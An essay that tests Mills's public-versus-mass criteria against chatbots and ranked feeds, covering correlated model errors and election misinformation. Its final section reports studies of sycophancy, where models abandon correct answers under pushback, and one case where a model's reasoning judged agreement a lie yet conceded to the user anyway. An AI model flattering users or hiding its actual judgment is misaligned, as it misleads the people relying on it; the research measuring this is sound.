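# Mills's test of public versus mass, applied to chatbots and ranked feeds

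## Mills's distinction between a public and a mass

C. Wright Mills (1916–1962) was an American sociologist who studied power and social class in the United States after the Second World War. In *The Power Elite* (1956), he argued that the heads of the largest corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch of government had come to make the country's most important decisions among themselves. In chapter 13, "The Mass Society", he asked what had become of ordinary citizens, who are usually said to have the final say in a democracy.

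Mills bases his answer on a distinction between two ways a population can form its opinions, as a public or as a mass. Members of a public discuss matters with one another, can reply to what they hear, and can act on what they conclude, all without institutional control. Members of a mass receive their opinions from a few people, mostly through the press and broadcasting. They cannot reply with any effect and can act only through channels that authorities control.

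Mills had newspapers, radio, film and television in mind. Chatbots and ranked feeds have since become common. A chatbot is a language model that a company offers to users as a conversation partner. A ranked feed is a stream of posts that an algorithm orders by predicting how each user will react. Both differ from radio on the criteria Mills used to distinguish a public from a mass, so those criteria are an obvious test for them, though not an easy one to apply.

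Mills started from a picture of democracy that he traced to the eighteenth century. Small circles of citizens discuss their common affairs. People who move between the circles spread opinions, the circles grow into associations and parties, and a parliament continues the discussion and turns its outcome into law. Mills compared this to the economists' free market. Public opinion comes out of many conversations, none of which dominates the rest, just as a price comes out of many bargains, none large enough to fix it. The picture assumes that the individual conscience is the final judge, that people's interests fundamentally agree, that citizens reason before they act, and that governments then do what the citizens have decided. Mills thought history had damaged all these assumptions, and he called the picture a fairy tale as an account of American power in his own time. He still wanted to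 say how far a society was from matching it, so he needed something to measure.

### The four dimensions

*The Power Elite* distinguishes a public from a mass along "at least four dimensions". The simplest is the ratio of people who express opinions to people who receive them. The scale runs from two people talking personally with each other to one spokesman talking through a network to millions of listeners and viewers. In between, Mills placed political rallies, sessions of parliament, court debates, small circles dominated by one man, and open circles in which talk moves freely among fifty people. In a public, "virtually as many people express opinions as receive them"; in a mass, far fewer people express opinions than receive them. He considered the shift in this ratio more central than anything else to the modern problem of public opinion. A fall in the ratio marks the move towards a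 mass, though at one point the book has "higher ratio" where the argument needs "lower". The ratio does not measure whether the opinions are any good or differ from one another.

Mills's next criterion is the possibility of answering back "without internal or external reprisals being taken". He did not explain the two adjectives, but they probably refer to punishment from inside the group, such as ridicule or exclusion, and from outside it, such as dismissal or arrest. In a public, people have a chance to answer any publicly expressed opinion "immediately and effectively", which is difficult or impossible for an individual in a mass. A reply must therefore be prompt, have some effect and bring no serious reprisals. Technology can prevent replies, as when equipment carries sound in only one direction, and so can custom. Mills noted that informal rules, which may differ from the official ones,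 often settle who may speak, when and for how long. At the extreme, he imagined a monopoly of communication so complete that its audiences could not answer back even in private.

Mills's third dimension is how easily opinion takes effect in "decisions of powerful consequence", by which he meant collective action. People's position in the structure of power limits what they can do together. That structure may encourage collective action or block it, confine it to local matters or allow it a wider scope, and permit it continuously or only now and then. In a public, opinion readily leads to effective action, even against the prevailing authorities if necessary, whereas in a mass the authorities organise and control the channels through which anyone can act. Free and equal discussion is therefore not enough to meet this criterion.

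The last criterion is autonomy, the freedom of discussion from penetration by authoritative institutions with their "sanctions and controls". A public has this autonomy, whereas in a mass the agents of these institutions move among the people and reduce any independence they have in forming opinions through discussion. Mills gives severe examples: the Nazi system of street and block wardens, the Soviet cell, and the *kumi* of eighteenth-century Japan, groups through which the authorities reached into everyday life. At the extreme, informers and general suspicion frighten everyone into uniformity. The formal structure of power then coincides with the informal flow of influence between people, and discussion ends.

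These dimensions affect one another. Mills observed that when very few people speak to very many, the technical conditions alone may rule out a free reply. He still treated the dimensions as separate, and in practice a group can be high on some and low on others. The members of a debating club may all speak, reply and answer to nobody, yet decide nothing. On a staff forum that the employer reads, everyone may post and reply but lack autonomy. If each dimension could only be high or low, there would be sixteen combinations, with a public high on every dimension and a mass low on every one. Mills said that one could build models of several types of society from these dimensions. He worked out only these two because his subject was the decline of the public that the middle classes of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had formed. The other combinations matter more for media developed after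 his death.

### Discussion and the formal media

Mills added a quicker way to tell the two types apart, by their dominant mode of communication. In a community of publics, people form opinions mainly by discussion. Newspapers and broadcasts, where they exist, "enlarge and animate discussion" by carrying the talk of one primary public to another. A primary public is a circle of people who discuss matters directly, such as a family at table, colleagues at work, or the regulars of a café. In a mass society, the formal media dominate, and publics are reduced to media markets. A media market, in Mills's usage, consists of everyone exposed to the content of a given medium. Its members need not have anything else in common or talk to one another.

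Whether mass media turn a public into a mass therefore depends on whether they add to the discussion between people or replace it. The American sociologist Charles Cooley, writing in 1909 before radio and television, expected them to add to it. He thought better communication would widen the competition of ideas and eliminate those that survived only because people had nothing to compare them with. Mills quoted this hope and judged that it had not been fulfilled. He thought television in particular had encroached on small-scale, unhurried talk. He also doubted that people used the variety of media to check one source against another. Most, he wrote, chose sources that already agreed with them, and the sources mostly offered variations on a few standard themes.

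Readers of Mills differ over what counts as discussion. The sociologist Koller, in *Mills' Anticipation of Habermas' Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, equates it with face-to-face talk, as opposed to communication through media. *Another Side of C.Wright Mills*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, likewise takes him to mean person-to-person talk in public places, and doubts that Americans have used the internet for political discussion of any substance. Mills's examples support this reading, but his definitions require only that people can express opinions, reply promptly and act, and don't mention a shared room. Talk on any network starts at a disadvantage under the stricter reading, while the looser one allows that a network could support a public if it met the four criteria.

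### Extreme types and real mixtures

Mills insisted that public and mass are "extreme types", constructions that pick out features of reality, and that every actual society mixes them. The United States, he wrote, was not altogether a mass society and had never been altogether a community of publics. He thought it had moved a considerable way along the road to a mass society but had not reached the end, which was totalitarianism, as in Nazi Germany and Communist Russia. In his view, American media markets had not yet wholly overcome primary publics. In an earlier essay he had called the American situation "half-mass and half-public".

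Koller identifies these as ideal types in the German sociologist Max Weber's sense, deliberately one-sided models that an investigator compares with the facts to see how far the facts depart from them. As an ideal type, a public can serve as a standard even though no society has ever met it. Koller objects that Mills did not use the term consistently in this way. When Mills wrote that the public had declined and was being transformed into a mass, he implied that Americans had once come close to the ideal, and Koller finds no evidence for such a golden age. The objection is fair, but it weakens the chapter's history more than its criteria, because one can score a medium on the ratio of givers to receivers without knowing how people talked in 1790.

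Research from the 1940s and 1950s also supports the idea of a mixture. *Mass Society, Mass Culture, and Mass Communication* (Lang and Lang, 2009) recounts how studies of factories, slums, army units and voters kept finding that personal ties and group norms shaped what people believed and did, sometimes against the pressure of formal organisations and propaganda. Critics of mass society theory took these findings as a refutation, but Mills had already taken much of this research into account. He wrote that primary publics resist and refract what the media send them, and that advertisers had begun to try personal persuasion because of this.

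### A town meeting and a radio network

Two hypothetical cases, one on the public side and one on the mass side, illustrate the four dimensions. The first is a New England town meeting, where the voters of a small town debate and decide local business, with 200 people attending and 40 of them speaking. The second is an American radio network of the 1950s that carries a politician's speech to a million listeners. Mills scored societies, so scoring a single setting or medium extends his method a little, by asking what condition a population would be in if all its opinions formed in this one way.

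| Dimension | Town meeting | Radio network |
|---|---|---|
| Givers to receivers | 40 speakers to 200 hearers, or one to five; the rest may speak if they wish | One speaker to a million hearers |
| Answering back | At once, before the same audience, with a chance of changing the motion | By letter, days later, with little chance that other listeners will learn of it |
| Opinion in action | A vote the same evening, binding on the town | No outlet in the broadcast itself; listeners may vote later, among candidates whom parties have chosen |
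| Autonomy | Neighbours conduct the debate, though officials may prepare the agenda | The company, its advertisers and the government's licensing agency control the broadcast; talk at home remains free |

The town meeting comes close to Mills's public but falls short of it. One speaker to five hearers is some way from parity. A shopkeeper can attack the town's largest employer on the spot, but may face reprisal in lost customers by the end of the week. The meeting can decide to repair a bridge but not to end a war, so it has little power over decisions of great consequence. Its autonomy is harder to judge because the meeting is itself an organ of government. In Mills's account of classic democracy, formal authority belongs to the public and to representatives whom the public can elect or remove. This suggests that authority infiltrates the discussion when a party boss sends agents into the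 hall to note who votes which way, but not when citizens govern themselves.

Radio clearly fits Mills's description of a mass, both in its ratio of speakers to listeners and in how little chance listeners have to reply. Mills described the politician who addresses a national network "with appropriate personal touches" and speaks to a million people he will never see. His personal tone doesn't change the ratio or let listeners answer him. An entry on mass communication in a Dartmouth research guide lists the phone-in programme as one of the special cases in which a mass medium carries live two-way conversation. Even so, ten callers in an hour raise the number of speakers only from one to eleven, against a million listeners, and a producer decides which calls go on air.

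On a literal reading, network radio only partly meets Mills's fourth criterion for a mass, lack of autonomy, and meets it far less than the Nazi block system did. In Mills's definition, agents penetrate the mass, but American networks sent no informers into people's homes. Those who decided what went out controlled the broadcasts, and listeners could say what they liked about them afterwards. Mills dealt with such cases through the idea of manipulation, power that its holders exercise without the knowledge of those it influences, but he did not include that idea in the four criteria.

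The Dartmouth entry attributes to Mills a shorter definition of mass communication, with two key marks: relatively few people can be communicators, and feedback is very limited. These cover the ratio and answering back but leave out action and autonomy. The omission is understandable, since the purpose of a handbook is to explain what kind of channel radio is, not what its listeners can do about a war. But anyone who uses the short version will conclude that a medium passes Mills's test for a public as soon as it lets many people speak and reply.

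### From Dewey to Habermas

Mills took the idea of a public that exists through discussion chiefly from the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. Dewey wrote *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) to answer the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had argued that policy was too remote from ordinary people's lives for them to judge it, and that others could easily manipulate their opinions. Dewey replied that the main problem was the lack of a community in which people could work out their common problems together, rather than a lack of information. He thought such a community could overcome ignorance and narrow self-interest.

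Koller holds that reading this book shaped Mills's account of how the public had changed. Dewey's influence on Mills extended beyond the subject of media. Dunn (2018), in *Toward a Pragmatist Sociology*, finds that Mills took from Dewey the conviction that social science should help people deal with their society's problems, and that Dewey's themes of communication, knowledge and democracy stayed in Mills's work after he turned to European theorists. According to *C. Wright Mills and the Theorists of Power*, Mills adapted Dewey in his writing on trade union leaders to describe "political publics", which are groups of politically alert people who discuss and organise, and whose pressure union leaders must consider. This description already links discussion with action, as the four criteria later would.

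Lang and Lang trace the concept of mass to the German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies, who described modern society as people living peacefully side by side, connected and yet detached. In the 1930s the American sociologist Herbert Blumer used the word more narrowly, for separate individuals who attend to the same object for a time while keeping their family, friends and local loyalties. A radio audience is a mass in Blumer's sense for as long as the programme lasts, and its members can return to being a primary public over supper. Mills made a much larger claim by using the word for a lasting condition of society.

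Mills had the whole scheme by the early 1950s. His essay "Mass Society and Liberal Education", in Mills and Summers's collection *The Politics of Truth*, sets out the four dimensions and both definitions almost word for word as they appear in *The Power Elite*. One difference is that the essay calls the second dimension "the organization of communication" and treats the chance to answer back as its most decisive aspect. Answering back was thus one test of how a society arranges who can speak to whom.

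The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas revived Mills's definition in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1989; first published in German in 1962). The book describes how private citizens in the eighteenth century began to hold governments to account through reasoned debate, in coffee houses and in print, and how large organisations later replaced much of that debate with publicity staged to win approval. At the end of the book, Habermas needed a way to tell how public an opinion is, so he quoted Mills's definitions of public and mass in full and credited him with "empirically usable criteria".

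Habermas then fitted Mills's criteria to his own model, which distinguishes the informal opinions people form in private life from the formal opinions institutions issue. Where only staged publicity links the two, he wrote, all four marks of a mass are present. A public could exist in a large modern state only if members debated critically inside their parties and associations, and if that debate connected with the exchanges between those organisations and the state. He considered an opinion more or less public according to how it came about, which agrees with Mills's insistence on mixtures of public and mass. This also shifts attention from the channel to how people reach their opinions, so the same sentence may be public opinion if the speaker reached it through argument but not if they heard it in an advertisement.

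Koller points out that Habermas borrowed the definition without noticing that Mills had already outlined the historical argument of Habermas's own book. Mills had described a change of scale, from a small electorate of educated men with property to a mass electorate, and a change of organisation, from the individual in a local community to large associations and parties. Habermas also warned in his preface that the public sphere he studied belonged to a particular epoch, and that one could not generalise it into an ideal type and transfer it to any situation that looked formally similar. Anyone who applies Mills's criteria to a new medium has to answer that warning. A reasonable response is that the four criteria concern relations between people, such as who speaks and who can reply, and that questions about these relations still make sense when the technology changes. Answering them may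 take more care than it did in 1956.

### Chat assistants and ranked feeds

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model that people address by typing or speaking. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. At that stage it would continue almost anything in almost any manner, so its developer adds post-training, which is further training that shapes its tone, what it declines to do, and how it handles disputed questions. The service's operator usually also supplies a system prompt, which contains instructions that precede every conversation and that users do not normally see.

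When a user writes a message, the software sends the model the system prompt and the conversation so far, and the model generates a reply. If the user objects, the objection becomes part of the text the model uses for its next reply, so the assistant can respond to that particular objection within seconds by defending, qualifying or withdrawing its earlier answer. Meanwhile, the company uses post-training and the system prompt to set the model's general behaviour for all users together (central tuning).

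A ranked feed, like those on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, shows people one another's posts. Anyone with an account can post, and far more posts exist than anyone could read. The platform's software gathers candidate posts for each user, predicts how likely that user is to watch, like, share or reply to each, and combines these predictions into a score that largely determines the order. Two people who follow the same accounts can see different posts at the top.

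Ranked feeds and chat assistants both seem to be improvements on the radio network. The listener of 1956 had no transmitter, and a feed gives everyone something like one, which seems to restore the balance between those who give opinions and those who receive them. Radio failed most plainly on answering back, since listeners could not interrupt, and here the assistant seems to pass easily. Its user can interrupt after any answer, ask for reasons, or offer a counterexample and get a reply to it, without necessarily risking the neighbours' displeasure. The assistant seems to do even better on the ratio of givers to receivers, because each conversation resembles the end of Mills's scale where two people talk personally with each other. But the same model, with the same post-training, is holding millions of other such conversations, which resembles the opposite end of the scale, where one voice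 addresses millions.

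## How many people speak when one model talks to everyone

Mills's first criterion, the ratio of givers to receivers of opinion, can depend on whether one counts within each conversation or across the whole system. For a telephone network, the ratio is the same either way, because each call joins two people who speak for themselves. For a chat assistant, the two ratios differ, because a few models supply the replies in all the conversations.

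In UC Davis' *Risks of AI Mirror Social Media*, the communication scholar Martin Hilbert distinguishes chatbots from both broadcasting and social media because they create one-on-one exchanges that feel like talking with another person. Cybernetic Forests' *Address Not Found (Part 2)*, an essay on AI as a communication medium, rejects this one-on-one view and identifies the "one" at the other end as the company that designs and runs the system, much as a newspaper is one source although many people write it. Even a company that leaves its model's output alone has made an editorial decision.

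The essay also warns against treating the model's output as a discussion among the many people whose writing trained it. Counting them all as givers of opinion would give a better ratio than any town meeting has, but training blends their words until nothing remains of what each author meant, and they never addressed the person who is asking.

Mills wanted to know how a whole population gets its opinions, and counting speakers across the whole network fits that purpose better than counting them in each conversation. If a company hired a thousand clerks to read one script over the telephone, it would hold a thousand one-to-one conversations, but few people would say that a thousand people had given their opinions. Counting by conversation does capture the fact that chatbot users, unlike radio listeners, speak too. But no other user hears what one user says, so it adds nothing to the opinions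 that the rest of the population receives.

### How many people the models reach

More than a billion people now use AI, and a few companies' models answer most of them. The best figures on political use come from the United States, where the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, before the midterm elections. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

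Labow describes these users as few, which is true as a share of the electorate. But the United States has more than 260 million adults, so 10% is over 26 million people, compared with the million listeners of Mills's radio politician. These users are split among several chatbots, though, and some had only planned to ask one.

Other surveys found similar or higher figures. McQue (2026), in the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, searched for information with them. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, cite a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans said they had looked up election information with AI. That question was broader than AP-NORC's,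 which may explain much of the gap.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in a sample from one week in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's story. This figure looks far smaller than those in the polls but is compatible with them, because a person may hold hundreds of conversations on other subjects and only one about the ballot. Mills's ratio concerns people, so the polls, which count people, are the better measure of reach.

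The polls miss people who get a model's words secondhand. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, estimates in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that roughly 25% of American adults use chatbots daily, but only a small proportion of voters knowingly turn to them for politics. It adds that journalists, election officials and campaigns increasingly use language models for research and to produce content. Voters who have never used a chatbot may therefore still read text that one wrote.

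### The effective number of voices

Counting across the network need not mean counting each model as a single speaker. A model's answers vary, because users phrase their questions differently and because the software chooses each next word partly at random. A thousand different answers are closer to a thousand voices than a thousand copies are. A formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between:

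effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of answers and r is the average correlation between any two of them. Suppose a thousand users ask a chatbot the same policy questions, and someone scores each answer from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for). The effective number is 1,000 if one user's scores are no guide to another's (r = 0), and 1 if everyone gets the same scores (r = 1).

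The formula comes from the variance of an average. If single answers have variance s², the average of n independent answers has variance s²/n, so the average grows steadier as n rises. When the answers correlate, the variance of the average rises to s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because answers that lean the same way do not cancel out. Setting this equal to s²/m and solving for m gives the effective number, which is the number of independent answers whose average would be equally steady. Kohli (2026) takes the formula from the statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

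With n = 1,000 and an illustrative r of 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.2 = 200.8, and the effective number is about 5. Adding users hardly changes this, because for large n the effective number approaches 1/r, which here is 5. A million users would also hear about five independent voices, and the ratio of voices to hearers would drop from one in 200 to one in 200,000. Lowering the correlation has a large effect. At r = 0.01, a thousand answers count as 91 independent ones.

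This goes further than Mills's ratio, which counts speakers even if they all agree. A chatbot has no separate speakers to count, so we have to ask instead how much its answers differ.

Answers may also correlate because they are true. If a thousand people ask when the polls close and all get the right time, r is close to 1 and nobody is worse off, so researchers often correlate errors instead of answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro 2026) reports that human forecasters' errors also correlate, typically at 0.1 to 0.3, which makes a thousand people count as only three to ten independent ones. The imaginary chatbot with r = 0.2 falls inside that range. A low effective number therefore counts against chatbots only if the number would have been higher without them.

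### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues measured how much language models repeat themselves and one another. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. The researchers then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists for similarity. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

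When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. These similarity scores are not correlations, so 0.8 cannot serve as r in the formula.

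Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison with unrelated requests exaggerates how similar the answers are. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and usually a tone, even when their ideas differ. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but less than the original comparison suggested.

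Neither team established how much people's answers would have varied. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% used a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to crowdsource human answers as a baseline but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Metaphors and advertising copy also differ from political opinions, on which companies give their models special instructions, so answers about rent control could be more or less alike than answers about time.

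### The same mistake, many times over

Election information shows more directly how widely a single fault can spread. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to ask seven AI services common voter questions during the 2026 midterm campaign. The researchers took the questions' wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

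*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of the answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that some of the research had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit that did the research replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the web and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny.

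In one of its mistakes, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. A model can repeat this mistake to anyone in the district who asks, at any hour, until someone corrects the model or its sources, whereas an election clerk would mislead only the people at one counter.

Invented poll figures reached all seven services during the same campaign. On 20 October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted inventing survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found the firm's figures in 869 of the collected answers, covering 15 of the 63 races. Copilot repeated them in 298 answers, ChatGPT in 258 and Google's Gemini in 13. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and the researchers found none that questioned the pollster.

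None of the services cited Wedgewood's own website. They drew the figures from websites that gather polls from many firms, and several used the same websites. Counting each company as a separate voice would therefore have overstated the number of speakers, since seven services repeated figures that one firm had invented. However, the 869 answers were only about 0.6% of those collected, and they came from a test, so they do not show how many voters saw the figures. Older media also spread the figures, and *The New York Times* was among the organisations that included Wedgewood's polls in their collections.

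Models may also take in one another's mistakes. Schaul and Duncan, reporters at *The Washington Post*, had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every U.S. county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The errors often came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated. When a chatbot cites such a site, a second source seems to confirm the claim, although the site may also have gotten it from a model.

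### Different questions and rival models

Every listener hears the same radio speech, but people ask a chatbot their own questions and get different answers. Bot Mutiny recounts a test in which NPR's reporters posed as three kinds of voter and asked five chatbots about New York races. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some of which included a claim to be in a hurry, four gave lists to both a liberal who cared about abortion rights and a conservative who opposed gun regulations. The lists followed each voter's stated preferences, so one model could point two people towards different candidates.

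This differs from broadcasting, and it lowers the correlation between answers. But the variety came from the users, whose preferences the chatbots matched to names. When a user took no clear side, the chatbots behaved alike. None of the five recommended anyone to the third voter, an independent worried about the cost of living.

The wording of a request also affects how varied the answers are. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet who avoided clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Users can therefore get some extra variety by asking for it, and an operator could ask for all its users through the system prompt.

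People can also switch between companies. Mills accepted that, as long as nobody had a monopoly of the media, a person could resist what any one medium put out by comparing it with others, though he doubted that many people did. Competition between chatbots protects users only if the chatbots make different mistakes and users compare their answers.

The voting test shows why the mistakes must differ. Suppose a voter checks Claude's answer against ChatGPT's, and Claude is wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong one time in thirty. If Claude is also wrong whenever ChatGPT is, both are wrong one time in ten, which is the same risk as asking ChatGPT alone.

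Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which hardly changed after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula, three models with this correlation count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors correlated at 0.2 would count as about 2.1.

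Kohli found a weaker but still substantial correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also judged. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine models amounted to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were right on only 91% of the items.

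Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compares hundreds of models on one set of tests, reports that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. Newer models have since replaced most of those in all three studies, and forecasts and logical judgements differ from political opinions. If the correlations carried over to current models and political opinions, a population that spread its questions across all the main chatbots would hear between one and three independent voices, hardly more than from a single model and far fewer than the number of conversations.

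People might not compare chatbots at all. A wrong deadline looks just like a right one, so the answer itself gives them no reason to check it. If they do ask a second chatbot and it agrees, they may take that as confirmation even when both have copied an invented poll from the same table.

Spiro's data showed no clear sign that these shared errors had spread to skilled forecasters. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved in the models' direction, but only as much as expected from their moving closer to the true outcome. This is weak evidence that the models' errors don't spread to people, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and these forecasters were more accurate than the models and had little reason to follow them. Spiro also compared errors by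 topic and found that people's errors had resembled the models' before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87 across just five topics. The models had probably learned these errors from what people wrote.

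## What happens to a user's reply to a chatbot

Under Mills's second criterion, members of a public can answer an opinion promptly, with some effect and without reprisal. Chatbot users can reply promptly, but it is harder to judge how much effect a reply has, because the effect can occur in several places.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about rent control, and it answers that capping rents leads landlords to let fewer flats. The user replies that this is wrong because it leaves out the tenants who could afford to stay in their homes. That reply can have an effect at four levels.

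| What the reply can change | Who or what receives it | How strongly it acts |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the conversation | The model | At once, and sometimes enough to reverse the answer |
| The user's later conversations | Software that builds a memory of the user | For a long time, but only for this user |
| Other people's conversations | The company's training process, along with many other users' messages and ratings | Hardly at all for one user, strongly if many users lean the same way |
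| The company's written rules | Staff who review public feedback | For every user, but only if staff adopt the change |

### The rest of the conversation

At this level, only the model receives the user's objection, which can greatly change its next answer. Most research on pushback is about whether the answer changes too much. The usual worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits.

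Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when it endorses a claim that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The paper has a separate label for contested claims, on which evidence or experts disagree, and that label would probably apply to the objection about rent control. A good answer might accept the point about tenants and keep the point about landlords.

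Researchers can separate a justified correction from a surrender most easily when a question has a known answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and met each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee then measured how often a model dropped a right answer (the cave rate, k) and how often it repaired a wrong one (the correction rate, c). If a is the share of answers that were right at first, the challenge changes accuracy by

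Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

The first term is the gain from corrected answers, and the second is the loss from abandoned ones. The challenge therefore helps whenever a is below c/(c + k).

Qwen3-4B, for example, got 66% of one set of questions right at first. When its replies could run to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. The corrections added about 14.7 percentage points to its accuracy (0.34 × 0.432) and the abandoned answers removed about 9.0 (0.66 × 0.136), so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With a limit of 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Tests that cut replies short can therefore hide a model's corrections and make it look more sycophantic than it is.

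By the same formula, a model that started with 90% of its answers right would lose about 8 points if it abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones at those rates. But the rates change with the questions. On an easier set, Qwen3-4B started at 86%, abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and still gained 3.9 points.

Commercial models differ in how they handle pushback. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven of them from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They replayed the same conversation with and without one line of pushback and measured the difference in how often the model changed its answer. On 240 short moral cases, the models most affected by a user stating the opposite opinion were not the ones most affected by a user only disputing the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion,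 but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7, while neither kind of pushback had a measurable effect on Claude Opus 5. Someone who writes "I think rent control works" may therefore get a different result from someone who writes "are you sure?"

Pushback also had more effect on close questions. The effect was nearly 40 points larger for cases that a model had judged differently on repeated tries than for cases where it had always given the same answer.

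Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could check whether a change was a correction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculations in 15% of its replies when nobody challenged it, and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with written calculations ended with the correct answer. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any calculation, and it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. The rate of changed answers alone would not distinguish these two behaviours.

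Users can also keep arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who spent up to 25 turns defending either a false factual belief or a stereotype about a group of people. The researchers counted it as a collapse when the chatbot endorsed the claim as a general truth.

| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
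|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model never stated the correct fact. Even so, persistence worked on every model. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted stereotypes more because developers explicitly train them not to endorse stereotypes, but give them no comparable training to hold on to correct facts.

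These collapses occurred even though the simulated user had no good arguments. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% for fallacious appeals to logic and 21.6% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so timing may explain part of the difference.

### Reaction and response

Mills's contrast between "reaction" and "response" helps to decide whether a user has answered a chatbot that gives way to them. Mills wrote that in a society of media markets, people come to think of public opinion as a mere reaction to what the media put out, and he refused to call it a response. He was describing passive audiences and did not define the two words further. A fair reading is that a response addresses what somebody has said and depends on the reasons given, while exposure alone can cause a reaction.

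The contrast between reaction and response also applies to how a model handles a user's objection. One could keep the objection's tone and replace its reasons with bad ones. If the model gives way just as readily, it has reacted to pressure. Haiku 4.5's unexplained changes of side look like reactions. Sonnet 4.6 came closer to a response because it reworked the problem, though the user had offered only a doubt and the model had to find the error itself.

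Chatbots sometimes concede a point without changing their position in their reasoning. Several chatbots generate reasoning text before they answer, and Tang and colleagues read this text for the turns in which models gave in to users. In 50% to 89% of these cases, depending on the model and the type of claim, the text still contained the correct position. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, gave in at turn 12 to a user who insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning text described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the answer left the note out. A user who gets such a concession has not refuted anything.

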